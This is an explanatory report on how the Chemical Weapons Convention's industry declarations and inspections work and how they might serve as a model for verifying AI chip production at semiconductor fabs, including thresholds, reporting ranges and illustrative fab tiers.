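# Chemical Weapons Convention industry inspections as a precedent for verifying chip fabs

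## The Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical plants and chip fabs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they own. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted 193 member states; only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members comply with the treaty. They often visit commercial plants that make plastics, pesticides or medicines, because such plants could also supply a weapons programme.

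People who design ways to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to cite these visits as a precedent. Large AI systems run on specialised chips, and states that agreed to limit those chips would need a way to check what chip factories, known as fabs, produce.

### A ban that turns on purpose

Members of the Convention promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. Article II's definition of a chemical weapon covers the chemicals themselves as well as munitions and the equipment for firing them. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form one), is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

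The treaty defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are also broad. They cover industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement, including riot control. The treaty does not list forbidden purposes and treats any purpose that is not permitted as a weapons purpose.

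Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, an OPCW fact sheet from July 2000, gives the reasoning. The definition had to cover industrial chemicals that an army might turn into weapons, but it could not hinder legitimate trade in them. A simple list of banned substances would have outlawed useful products, and a weapons designer could have evaded it by inventing a new poison.

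The rule covers even toxic chemicals that the treaty does not list, as a recent case shows. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had died with epibatidine in his body, and concluded that someone had poisoned him. Epibatidine is a toxin from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have made it synthetically since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, include only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. But according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the treaty bans any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the substance came from an animal or a laboratory. The schedules determine which chemicals states must report and open to inspection, but they do not define what counts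 as a chemical weapon.

Inspectors can directly check only one half of the definition, the types and quantities of chemicals. These leave traces in tanks, pipework, stock records and sales ledgers, and inspectors can compare them with the purpose the owner gives. Nobody can observe an intention on a factory visit, so much of the OPCW's work in industry consists of checking types and quantities as a guide to it.

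Phosgene shows why this work has to happen in commercial plants. German forces first used the gas in December 1915, against British troops. It made up about a quarter of the poison gas that armies produced in the First World War and caused 85 per cent of the deaths from gas, according to the medical review *Mechanism of Phosgene-Induced Acute Lung Injury and Treatment Strategy*. Manufacturers now use it to make paints, pesticides, medicines and the precursors of polyurethane foam. *Phosgene-Induced acute lung injury* gives world output as about 12 million tonnes a year, while *Phosgene-induced acute lung injury (ALI)*, a separate review, gives about 15 million.

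No government will ban phosgene, because so much manufacturing depends on it. Inspectors also couldn't control it by watching military depots, because companies commonly make it on demand, from carbon monoxide and chlorine, in the plant that will use it. A foam manufacturer has an obvious reason to hold roughly as much phosgene as its process consumes, but it would struggle to explain a large surplus stored in cylinders with no process to use it. To tell the two situations apart, somebody has to know what the plant makes, how much, and where it goes. This question hardly arises with sarin, a nerve agent that has virtually no peaceful use.

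### The OPCW and its inspections

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW has three organs. Every member state has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and makes the final decisions on how the organisation applies the treaty. It also elects the 41 states on the Executive Council for two-year terms. The Council supervises inspections and considers suspected violations, and its substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority of all its members (28 votes). The chemical industry indirectly influences the Council's membership because, as a rule, 16 of the 41 seats go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions.

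The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, is the permanent staff. It processes declarations, selects sites and sends the inspectors, of whom there are about 100. Inspectors must be citizens of member states, but they may not take instructions from any government. They must be as unintrusive as the job allows and request only the information they need. If the Secretariat has a doubt about a state's compliance that it cannot resolve with that state's government, it must inform the Executive Council. Governments then decide what to do, and the Secretariat does not pass judgment on the state.

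Each member state must also set up a National Authority, a government office that works with the OPCW. This office collects declarations from companies, forwards them to the OPCW in The Hague and escorts the inspectors when they come, so chemical companies deal mostly with their own government.

There are three kinds of inspection, and they start in different ways. Routine inspections need no suspicion. A state declares certain sites, and the Secretariat visits some of them to check that the declaration is accurate. In the early years the main targets were weapons stockpiles and the facilities that destroyed them. As states have destroyed nearly all the weapons they declared, the emphasis has moved to industry. Routine inspections of plant sites whose chemical activities the treaty permits are called Article VI inspections, after the article that governs those activities. In 2025 the OPCW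 carried out 200 of these in 39 countries, including 130 at sites that make organic chemicals on none of the three schedules. It planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned in March that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the Secretariat from completing them all.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of violating the treaty may request a challenge inspection at any location in that state, declared or not. The Director-General must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at its border. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it may shield sensitive equipment and data unrelated to the treaty. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) judge the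 request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. No state had requested a challenge inspection when Bertha wrote in 2021.

An investigation of alleged use examines what happened at the site of a reported attack, so it has little to do with supervising factories. A state that believes an enemy has used chemical weapons against it can ask for help under Article X, and the Director-General must then send a team within 24 hours. A state can also seek an investigation through a challenge inspection. Like a challenge inspection, an investigation of alleged use requires a government to request it. In March 2026, in response to reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative.

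The Article VI inspections are the part of this system that interests people working on AI, because they are the main example of international inspectors routinely entering private factories across a whole industry. Other arms control inspections have been narrower. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes an arrangement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each monitored one of the other's factories. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on a far larger scale, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, but it inspects nuclear material, which comparatively few businesses handle. The OPCW deals with companies that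 sell products such as foam and weedkiller and have competitors, most of which have never had anything to do with weapons. The paper proposes a new AI inspectorate and takes the OPCW as the institutional model, especially for the way it involves industry.

### What a fab does

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. In advanced plants the wafers are 300 millimetres across, and automated carriers move them from machine to machine in sealed boxes that hold up to 25. The machines repeat a fairly small set of operations for each layer of the chip. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another adds a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design. Other machines etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, implant atoms that change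 how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result.

An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and can take more than a thousand steps to make. A wafer typically spends around three months in the plant and returns to the same types of machine many times. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month therefore has about 90,000 in progress on any given day, at every stage of completion. Technicians test the finished wafers, cut them into individual chips (dies) and package them, often at another company's plant in another country. The largest AI dies measure about 800 square millimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer, and some of those will be defective.

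Many fabs belong to foundries, companies that manufacture other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that AI systems run on, has no fab of its own. Wafers for a phone processor, a network switch and an AI chip may all pass through the same lithography machine in one afternoon. They differ in their masks and their recipe, the sequence of steps and settings that the factory's software assigns to each box of wafers. A visitor who identified every piece of equipment would therefore learn what the fab can make, but not much about what it is making.

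No international agreement limits the production of AI chips, and published proposals differ, so what such an agreement would require of a fab is partly guesswork, though the outline is fairly clear. States would first have to define which chips to cover, probably by some measure of performance. A declared fab would then report, for each period, how many wafers it started, finished and scrapped for each product, how many covered chips it produced, and who received them. Inspectors would need enough access to compare those figures with what was in the building.

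Counting the declared AI chips would be easier than verifying the rest of the fab's production, where the fab would have to show inspectors that wafers recorded as phone processors really were phone processors. AI chips, like phosgene, have many lawful uses, and nobody at the fab can know for certain what a buyer will do with them. An agreement would probably have to limit fab inspections to the type and quantity of chips, and leave checks on their use to later stages, for instance in the data centres where the chips end up.

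### Secret fabs and undeclared production runs

A state that wanted more AI chips than an agreement allowed could build a secret fab. It could also carry out an undeclared production run at a fab that inspectors already visit, processing wafers that it leaves out of its declaration or declares as something else. Discussions of verification often treat the two as one problem, although they require different evidence and different powers.

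*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes two separate tasks for the IAEA. At declared facilities, its inspectors measure material, check the plant's layout, watch through cameras, and compare what they find with the state's accounts. To find secret facilities, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information. The older IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while it was being inspected, and governments strengthened the system considerably as a result.

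Most clues to a secret chip fab would be outdoors or in other companies' order books. An advanced fab is a very large building that uses a lot of electricity and water, and it needs lithography machines that only a handful of companies make. Satellites, customs records and intelligence services might reveal these signs. They would be little help in finding an undeclared production run at a declared fab, because the building, power supply and machines would all have a legitimate purpose. The evidence would be inside the fab, in the masks, machine logs, wafer counts and the amount of materials used.

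A significant diversion could look small from outside the fab. Suppose the fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month diverted 300 of them, or one per cent, to undeclared AI chips. At sixty dies a wafer, with six in ten working, that would yield nearly 11,000 usable dies a month, or about 130,000 a year. This could happen even if the claim that nobody can hide an advanced fab is right, as it may well be. Perfect inspections at declared fabs, in turn, would not rule out a secret fab elsewhere.

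The Convention provides different inspections for hidden sites and for undeclared production runs at declared plants. Challenge inspections can reach a hidden site if a state is willing to make the accusation. Article VI inspections take place at declared plants and test whether each plant is doing what the state declared. The OPCW's long experience in industry is therefore directly relevant to detecting undeclared production runs, rather than hidden sites.

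## Deciding which plants must be declared

Only declared plants receive Article VI inspections. Each government draws up its own list from what companies tell its National Authority, and the Technical Secretariat cannot add a site that a government has left out. If a list looks incomplete, the Secretariat can only raise the matter with that government.

Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex set out what belongs in a declaration. Parts VI, VII and VIII each cover one of the three schedules. Part IX covers other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the treaty's term for plants that make organic chemicals not listed on any schedule.

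### The schedules and the thresholds

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the schedules and the criteria for placing a chemical on them. Placement on Schedule 1 depends mainly on whether anyone has developed, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, and whether it has any real peaceful use. A chemical with no such history can still qualify if its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent, if it is lethal enough to serve as a weapon, or if it is an ingredient in the last step of making a listed agent.

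Chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have more commercial use than those on Schedule 1. An OPCW background paper for a United Nations conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), describes Schedule 2 chemicals as useful for making weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large-scale commercial production. One of them, thiodiglycol, is a precursor of mustard gas and is also used in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, are also useful for weapons, but industry makes them in bulk.

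All the quantities in this table are for one calendar year.

| Category | Criteria | Examples | Declaration threshold | Verification threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons history or similar risk; little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any production at a state's main facility or its one extra facility for protective work; 100 g at other facilities | None: every declared facility is open to inspection |
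| Schedule 2, part A, with asterisk | Toxic chemical; limited commercial use | BZ, a drug that causes delirium | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | As above | Amiton, an abandoned pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Precursor; limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Weapons use or precursor; large commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
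| OCPF, general | Makes organic chemicals on no schedule | Urea, methanol | 200 tonnes, all such chemicals together | 200 tonnes, all such chemicals together |
| OCPF with a PSF plant | Makes an unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Malathion, an insecticide | 30 tonnes of one such chemical | 200 tonnes of one such chemical |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to the amount a plant produces, processes or consumes, so a factory that only buys thiodiglycol and uses it up still has to declare. The thresholds for Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs apply only to production. A Schedule 2 plant must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or expects to exceed it next year. A Schedule 3 plant must declare if it exceeded the threshold last year or expects to next year, and an OCPF only if it exceeded the threshold last year.

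India's National Authority CWC tells companies in *Thresholds* that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. Under the treaty text, that is true only for Schedule 2. For Schedule 3 the ratio is less than seven, and for ordinary OCPFs the two thresholds are the same, so any site that makes enough to be declared also makes enough to be inspected.

Schedule 1 barely affects commercial industry. Under Part VI, the *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. This limit is unusual in the treaty because it restricts equipment as well as output. One other facility may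 make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and further facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes need not declare anything.

### Why plants that make nothing on a schedule count

Many of the plants that governments declare make no scheduled chemical in declarable amounts. In Britain, 66 organisations filed declarations for unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025, compared with nine for Schedule 2 and none for Schedule 3, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The unscheduled category covers nearly every carbon compound outside the schedules, but excludes carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. It also excludes sites that make only explosives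 or only hydrocarbons.

These plants are on the list because of their equipment. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by the CWC UK National Authority, refers to their "versatile production capabilities". A US rule in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* states that the purpose is to identify facilities capable of producing chemical warfare agents or precursors. A factory that makes pesticides in batches already has reactors, corrosion-resistant pipes, ventilation and staff who know how to handle poisons. It might be able to make a nerve agent in the same building with different ingredients and a different procedure.

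The lower declaration threshold for PSF plants follows the same reasoning. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, the nerve agent VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A plant that already works with these elements is probably closer to weapons production than one that makes methanol.

Tonnage is a crude measure of capability. A urea plant may make hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year in continuous, single-purpose equipment that would be very hard to convert. A small pharmaceutical plant with flexible batch reactors may be far better suited to making a nerve agent, yet it can stay below 200 tonnes and go undeclared. The negotiators chose a measure that companies could easily calculate, and accepted that it would bring in many harmless plants and miss some capable ones. The Secretariat tries to correct for the harmless plants when it selects sites to inspect,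 but it can select only from the plants that have been declared.

### What a declaration contains

States declare less detail about chemicals that have more commercial use. For its main Schedule 1 facility, a state provides diagrams, an equipment inventory, production methods, the precursors used and the largest quantity stored at any time during the year. It must also give 180 days' notice of changes to the facility.

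Part VII, the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, requires the site's owner and address, along with each relevant plant's location within the site, main activities and production capacity for each declared chemical. The declaration must also state whether the plant is dedicated to the chemical or serves several purposes. It must include the total amount of each chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and the reason for the activity. If the site sells the chemical, the declaration must identify the buyer as another manufacturer, a trader or someone abroad.

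A Schedule 3 declaration names the chemical and its purpose, but gives production only as a range. Part VIII, the *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, sets five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

OCPF declarations contain even less information. Part IX, the *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, requires the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants and a production range. The ranges for general output are under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes and above 10,000 tonnes. PSF plants have a finer scale, starting with a band below 200 tonnes. The treaty does not require the state to name the individual chemicals, and the British guide warns companies that inspectors will arrive with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes.

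Declaring output as a range spares companies from revealing the exact figure, which a competitor could use to estimate their costs and market share. It also makes the declaration much less useful as a baseline. A Schedule 3 plant could increase production ninefold, from 1,100 to 9,900 tonnes a year, and still declare the same range. An inspector who wants to trace a particular 50 tonnes has to use the company's own records during the visit.

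States also report national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, including trade with each partner country. These totals cover much smaller users. The British government sets no minimum quantity for this reporting, and 253 organisations contributed figures in 2025. The CWC UK National Authority assures companies that appearing only in the national total does not open them to inspection.

Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, usually by 31 March. Forecasts for the coming year are due 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 facilities, and 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. If a Schedule 2 or 3 site later plans additional activity, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. The CWC UK National Authority (2025) acknowledges that companies may find forecasting extremely difficult.

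Declarations for OCPFs include no forecast of production, so a plant that began production in January 2026 might not have to be declared until the end of March 2027, almost fifteen months later.

### Two phosgene plants

Suppose that a company made 120 tonnes of phosgene last year and expects to make the same amount next year. Because this exceeds the 30-tonne declaration threshold, its government must declare the site and report production in the range of 30 to 200 tonnes. The OPCW cannot send a routine inspection for the phosgene, since the verification threshold is 200 tonnes. If the company had made 2,000 tonnes, the government would report the range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and the OPCW could select the site for inspection.

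The small company could lose its exemption in two ways. If it won a contract and planned to make 250 tonnes, its government would have to declare the change before the extra production began, and inspectors could then visit. Inspectors could also visit if the site made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals, such as solvents, because it would then qualify as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). A sizeable chemical plant has a fair chance of crossing at least one of these thresholds.

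### How declaring goes wrong

Late filing is the easiest failure to measure. Of the 88 states with something to declare for 2023, 68 (77 per cent) filed on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Ten of the 20 late states missed the deadline by more than 30 days. The Secretariat counts a state's whole submission as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline, so these figures can overstate punctuality.

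The latest figures show little change. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 69 states filed their 2024 declarations on time and 21 filed late. Kuwait filed its declaration on 30 March 2026, 364 days late. For 2025, 66 states with declarable activities met the deadline of 31 March 2026. They included China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, but not Denmark, Ireland or Singapore.

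Late filing was once much more common. Forty-eight states were late with their figures for 2003 and 47 with those for 2007, the year the Executive Council adopted a decision urging states to file on time. The number fell to eight for 2018, rose to 28 for 2019 and has stayed between 15 and 22 since. States are more punctual with forecasts. Only two were late with their 2026 forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 sites, and both filed within a week of the deadline. Far fewer states have to file these forecasts, and most of those that do have substantial chemical industries and experienced officials.

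The OPCW Secretariat cannot tell from a missing declaration alone whether a state has nothing to declare, because states with nothing to declare do not have to file, although some voluntarily send a "nil" declaration. By the end of March 2026 the OPCW had received 101 submissions for 2024, including 11 nil declarations, so about 90 member states had sent nothing. Most of them probably had nothing to declare. The Secretariat had to ask eight states that declared activities for 2022 but filed nothing for 2023 whether the activities had stopped.

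Some governments may not know what their own companies make. According to the OPCW (2019), only 112 member states, or 58 per cent, had complete legal provisions for collecting OCPF declarations. Without these provisions, a National Authority has to rely on companies to volunteer the information. The penalties for states are also weak. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that the Council "noted" the annual report on late declarations in March 2026.

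Even when companies declare on time, the OPCW can send inspectors to a plant that has closed or fallen below the verification threshold. Between January and March, its Secretariat may not yet have last year's figures, so it has to use those from the year before. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets companies that stopped declarable production of unscheduled chemicals during 2026 report the change early, so that the OPCW does not inspect them in the first three months of 2027. This works only if the company sends in the form.

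Trade figures provide a check that doesn't depend on one government's honesty. If Germany reports exporting 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to Brazil, Brazil should report importing the same amount from Germany. The two figures often disagree, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook Version 2013* has an annex on resolving the differences.

A discrepancy between two countries' figures is weak evidence that anyone diverted the chemical, because many discrepancies have mundane causes. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two countries count it in different years. One government may include small quantities or dilute mixtures that the other leaves out. Countries have also disagreed about whether goods passing through a port count as imports. The Conference defined "import" in a 2008 decision, which a WTO guide to export regulations covers.

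The lists also change slowly. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. No novichok was on any schedule at the time. The attack led the member states to amend Schedule 1, according to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022). They approved the change in November 2019, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Chemistry World reported that it was the first update to the lists in the Convention's history.

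The new entries did not cover the novichok used to poison Alexei Navalny in August 2020, according to the chemist Costanzi (2020), who suggested that it was A-262 or a close relative. The general purpose criterion made both attacks illegal whatever the schedules contained. But a state must declare production of Schedule 1 agents and keep its total holdings of them under a tonne, and neither rule applies to agents outside the schedules.

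The drafters had tried to reduce this problem by listing some chemicals as families. India's National Authority CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* identifies six such entries in part B of Schedule 2. Each describes a molecular structure and covers every chemical that fits it, including ones no one has made yet. A family entry is harder to evade than a named substance, but the Navalny case showed that a new molecule can still fall just outside the description.

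### What a fab agreement would have to list

A fab agreement would probably need to list both products, as the Convention's schedules do, and manufacturing capability, as its rules for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) try to do. If it listed only products, it would cover fabs that say they make AI chips but miss a fab that makes only phone processors, even though that fab could make an undeclared run of AI chips on the same machines once it had the masks. If it listed only capable fabs, inspectors would know where to go but would have no production figures to check.

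Capability should be easier to define for fabs than for chemical plants, because advanced chips require particular machines, but the obvious definitions have gaps. The nanometre figures in process names, such as "3-nanometre", no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip. An agreement could instead cover every fab with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. That would miss fabs like those of China's SMIC, which has made 7-nanometre chips by exposing each layer several times on older machines. A better test might be how densely a fab can pack transistors, whatever machines it uses.

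For products, a definition based on performance would work like a chemical family and cover new chips automatically. But designers can alter chips to fall outside such a definition, as Nvidia did after the United States introduced export controls in October 2022. The controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. A year later, the government extended the rule to cover such chips. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, which made it harder to escape the rule by dividing a large chip into smaller ones.

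Thresholds would be less useful for fabs than they are for chemical plants. In the earlier example, each wafer yielded about 36 usable AI dies, and the fab started 30,000 wafers a month, or about 1,000 a day. If the agreement exempted fabs making fewer than 10,000 AI chips a year, the whole allowance would take about 280 wafers, which this fab would start in under seven hours. The Convention needs generous thresholds because thousands of plants make organic chemicals. Advanced fabs are so few and so expensive that an agreement could require states to declare all of them, and set the threshold for covered chips at or near zero.

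If negotiators did want a threshold, they would have to choose its unit. A tonne of phosgene is as dangerous today as it was in 1997, but 10,000 AI chips provide far more computing power with each new generation. A threshold based on the combined performance of a fab's output would remain meaningful longer than one based on the number of chips.

Reporting production in ranges would work poorly for fabs, for the same reason that thresholds would. The one per cent diversion described earlier involved 300 wafers a month, and any range wide enough to protect a company's secrets would hide it. Fabs would have to report exact wafer counts, at least to the inspectorate, and more than once a year. A wafer spends about three months in the plant, so under an annual system a fab could start an undeclared run, finish it and ship the chips before its next declaration was due. Participating states with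 no relevant fabs should also have to file a nil declaration, so that a missing declaration always counts as a failure to report.

Trade records could provide a second check, as they do for chemicals, but chip records would be harder to match. A wafer may leave Taiwan for packaging in Malaysia, and the finished chip may go into a server in Mexico, so each country would count a different object. Lot numbers that stay with the chips through every stage would help more than national totals.

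The definitions would also need regular revision. Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year, so an amendment that took as long as the novichok one would arrive two generations late. A performance formula would avoid having to add each chip by name, but its threshold would still have to rise, or inspectors would eventually be checking ordinary laptops and game consoles. A technical committee could review the definitions each year and adjust the numbers within limits set in the treaty, leaving governments to negotiate only larger changes. States would have to trust the committee with commercially important decisions, and some would probably insist on a veto.

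### Three illustrative tiers of fab

The following tiers are only an illustration of how these choices might fit together. No government has proposed them.

Tier 1 would contain every fab that makes covered AI chips, in any quantity. Each fab would declare the full wafer, chip and customer figures outlined earlier every month. It would also forecast production for the next quarter. All Tier 1 fabs would be open to routine inspection, much like Schedule 1 facilities.

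Tier 2 would contain fabs that could make covered chips with their existing equipment but declare that they make none. These fabs correspond to OCPFs, and especially to PSF plants. Every quarter, Tier 2 fabs would declare exact wafer totals for each manufacturing process and an inventory of their lithography machines. They would also be open to inspection, because an undeclared production run would be easiest to pass off as ordinary business there. A Tier 2 fab would have to declare any change to making AI chips before it started the first wafer.

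Tier 3 would contain older fabs that could not make covered chips without major new equipment. Once a year they would report their location, their manufacturing processes, a production range and any lithography machines they had bought or sold. They would not face routine inspections, but would have to give 180 days' notice of an upgrade that would move them into Tier 2, the same notice the Convention requires for changes at a Schedule 1 facility.

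The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 would cause the most argument. A fab with older lithography machines might be able to make covered chips slowly, at high cost and with many defects. Its owner would say that no sensible company would do this, but a government trying to evade the agreement might be willing to pay. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to include plants that package AI chips and plants that make the high-speed memory those chips need, neither of which fits these tiers.

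## Giving international inspectors a legal right of entry

The Convention binds only the states that joined it, so declaring a plant does not by itself give inspectors a right to enter. A company making weedkiller in Louisiana, for example, has no direct obligation to the OPCW. Article VII therefore requires every member to write the treaty into its own law, with criminal penalties for breaking it. Article VI also requires each government to make sure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for peaceful purposes, according to *National Implementation Measures* by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws.

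Chemical companies had plenty of warning about inspections. Diplomats negotiated the treaty for two decades, and in the last few years of the talks, governments held trial inspections at working plants.

### Trial inspections at working plants

By August 1993, governments had run more than 200 trial inspections at their own and commercial sites, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology. Seven of the trials were American (two simulations and five mock inspections).

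The first US trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia, which made a Schedule 2 chemical that a weapons programme could turn into nerve agent. The company reported that the inspection took 100 hours of work and cost $10,000. Industry representatives distrusted the figure, because a real inspection would involve foreigners and probably different procedures. The Department of Defense estimated that an inspection would cost $200,000 to $500,000 at large, complex sites with secret defence work, mostly for preparation such as training escorts, covering sensitive equipment and holding rehearsals. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these estimates might be too high, since a company buys its covers only once and its staff get quicker with practice.

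In March 1990 a second team rehearsed the whole inspection process at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol. It practised the declaration, the first visit, a later routine visit and the drafting of a facility agreement, which sets out how inspections at a particular site will work. The company kept sensitive drawings in a locked container on the premises, so inspectors could consult them on later visits without taking them away.

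The third trial, in September 1990, tested how much a spy could learn. The team that visited Monsanto's herbicide plant at Luling, Louisiana, included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the site and whose job was to collect trade secrets. By looking around and reading plant records, he worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. But he had advantages that a real spy would lack: two and a half days for the task, no inspection duties, and looser supervision than his colleagues. The result is best read as a worst case, but it showed that the companies' worries about secrecy had some basis.

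### Why the trade associations backed the treaty

American chemical companies had not always supported this kind of agreement. After the First World War, part of the industry successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Attitudes changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their reputations.

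In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members came to own more than 90 per cent of US chemical capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would badly hurt their public image. They also wanted to help write the inspection rules rather than leave them to diplomats.

In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including representatives of roughly 95 per cent of the world's chemical production. Chemical industry associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work for a ban on chemical weapons. An international industry group then met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

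In June 1991 the associations asked for wider inspections than the diplomats had planned. The draft covered plants that handled particular dual-use chemicals, and most of these plants were in Western countries. The associations wanted random inspections at every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. This would make a visit to any one plant unlikely and spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. In return they expected procedures that protected their business secrets.

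The negotiators adopted part of this proposal, and it strongly influenced the treaty's coverage of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The US government first supported the idea, then helped narrow it after realising that it would expose sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule to protect their young chemical industries.

Trade gave companies another reason to support the treaty. Three years after it took effect, members would have to stop exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, so a country that stayed out could lose its supply. American companies also hoped the US government would relax its export controls, which were stricter than the treaty's, for countries that complied.

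### Which fears came true

The Office of Technology Assessment expected the OPCW to employ 250 to 400 inspectors, enough for a few thousand visits a year to sites of all kinds. The OPCW has about 100, and its full annual target for Article VI inspections is only 241, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

Most American plants faced very little chance of inspection from the start. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs combined in any one country. In 1997 the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told its clients that the government estimated about 1,000 US firms handled Schedule 3 chemicals above the threshold and about 3,000 manufacturers fell into the unscheduled category. A typical firm could therefore expect an inspection about once every 200 years. The firm's advisory, now online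 as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, still named the loss of trade secrets and "intrusive inspections by foreigners" as the most troublesome parts of the treaty.

The feared spying does not seem to have happened on any scale. No theft of trade secrets by an OPCW inspector appears to have become public, although a company may never find out how a rival got hold of its process. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that inspections would add only slightly to the risk, because bribing an employee was an easier way to get a company's secrets. Challenge inspections particularly worried defence contractors, but no state had requested one by 2021.

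Worries about small companies were better founded. When the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty in early 1993, only 110 took part. Many small manufacturers belonged to no association that followed the negotiations, and custom producers often could not predict what they would be making in a year.

The study also warned that lawsuits over whether inspections were constitutional could delay the treaty and embarrass the United States. Congress caused most of the delay and embarrassment that followed.

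### The United States: consent or a warrant

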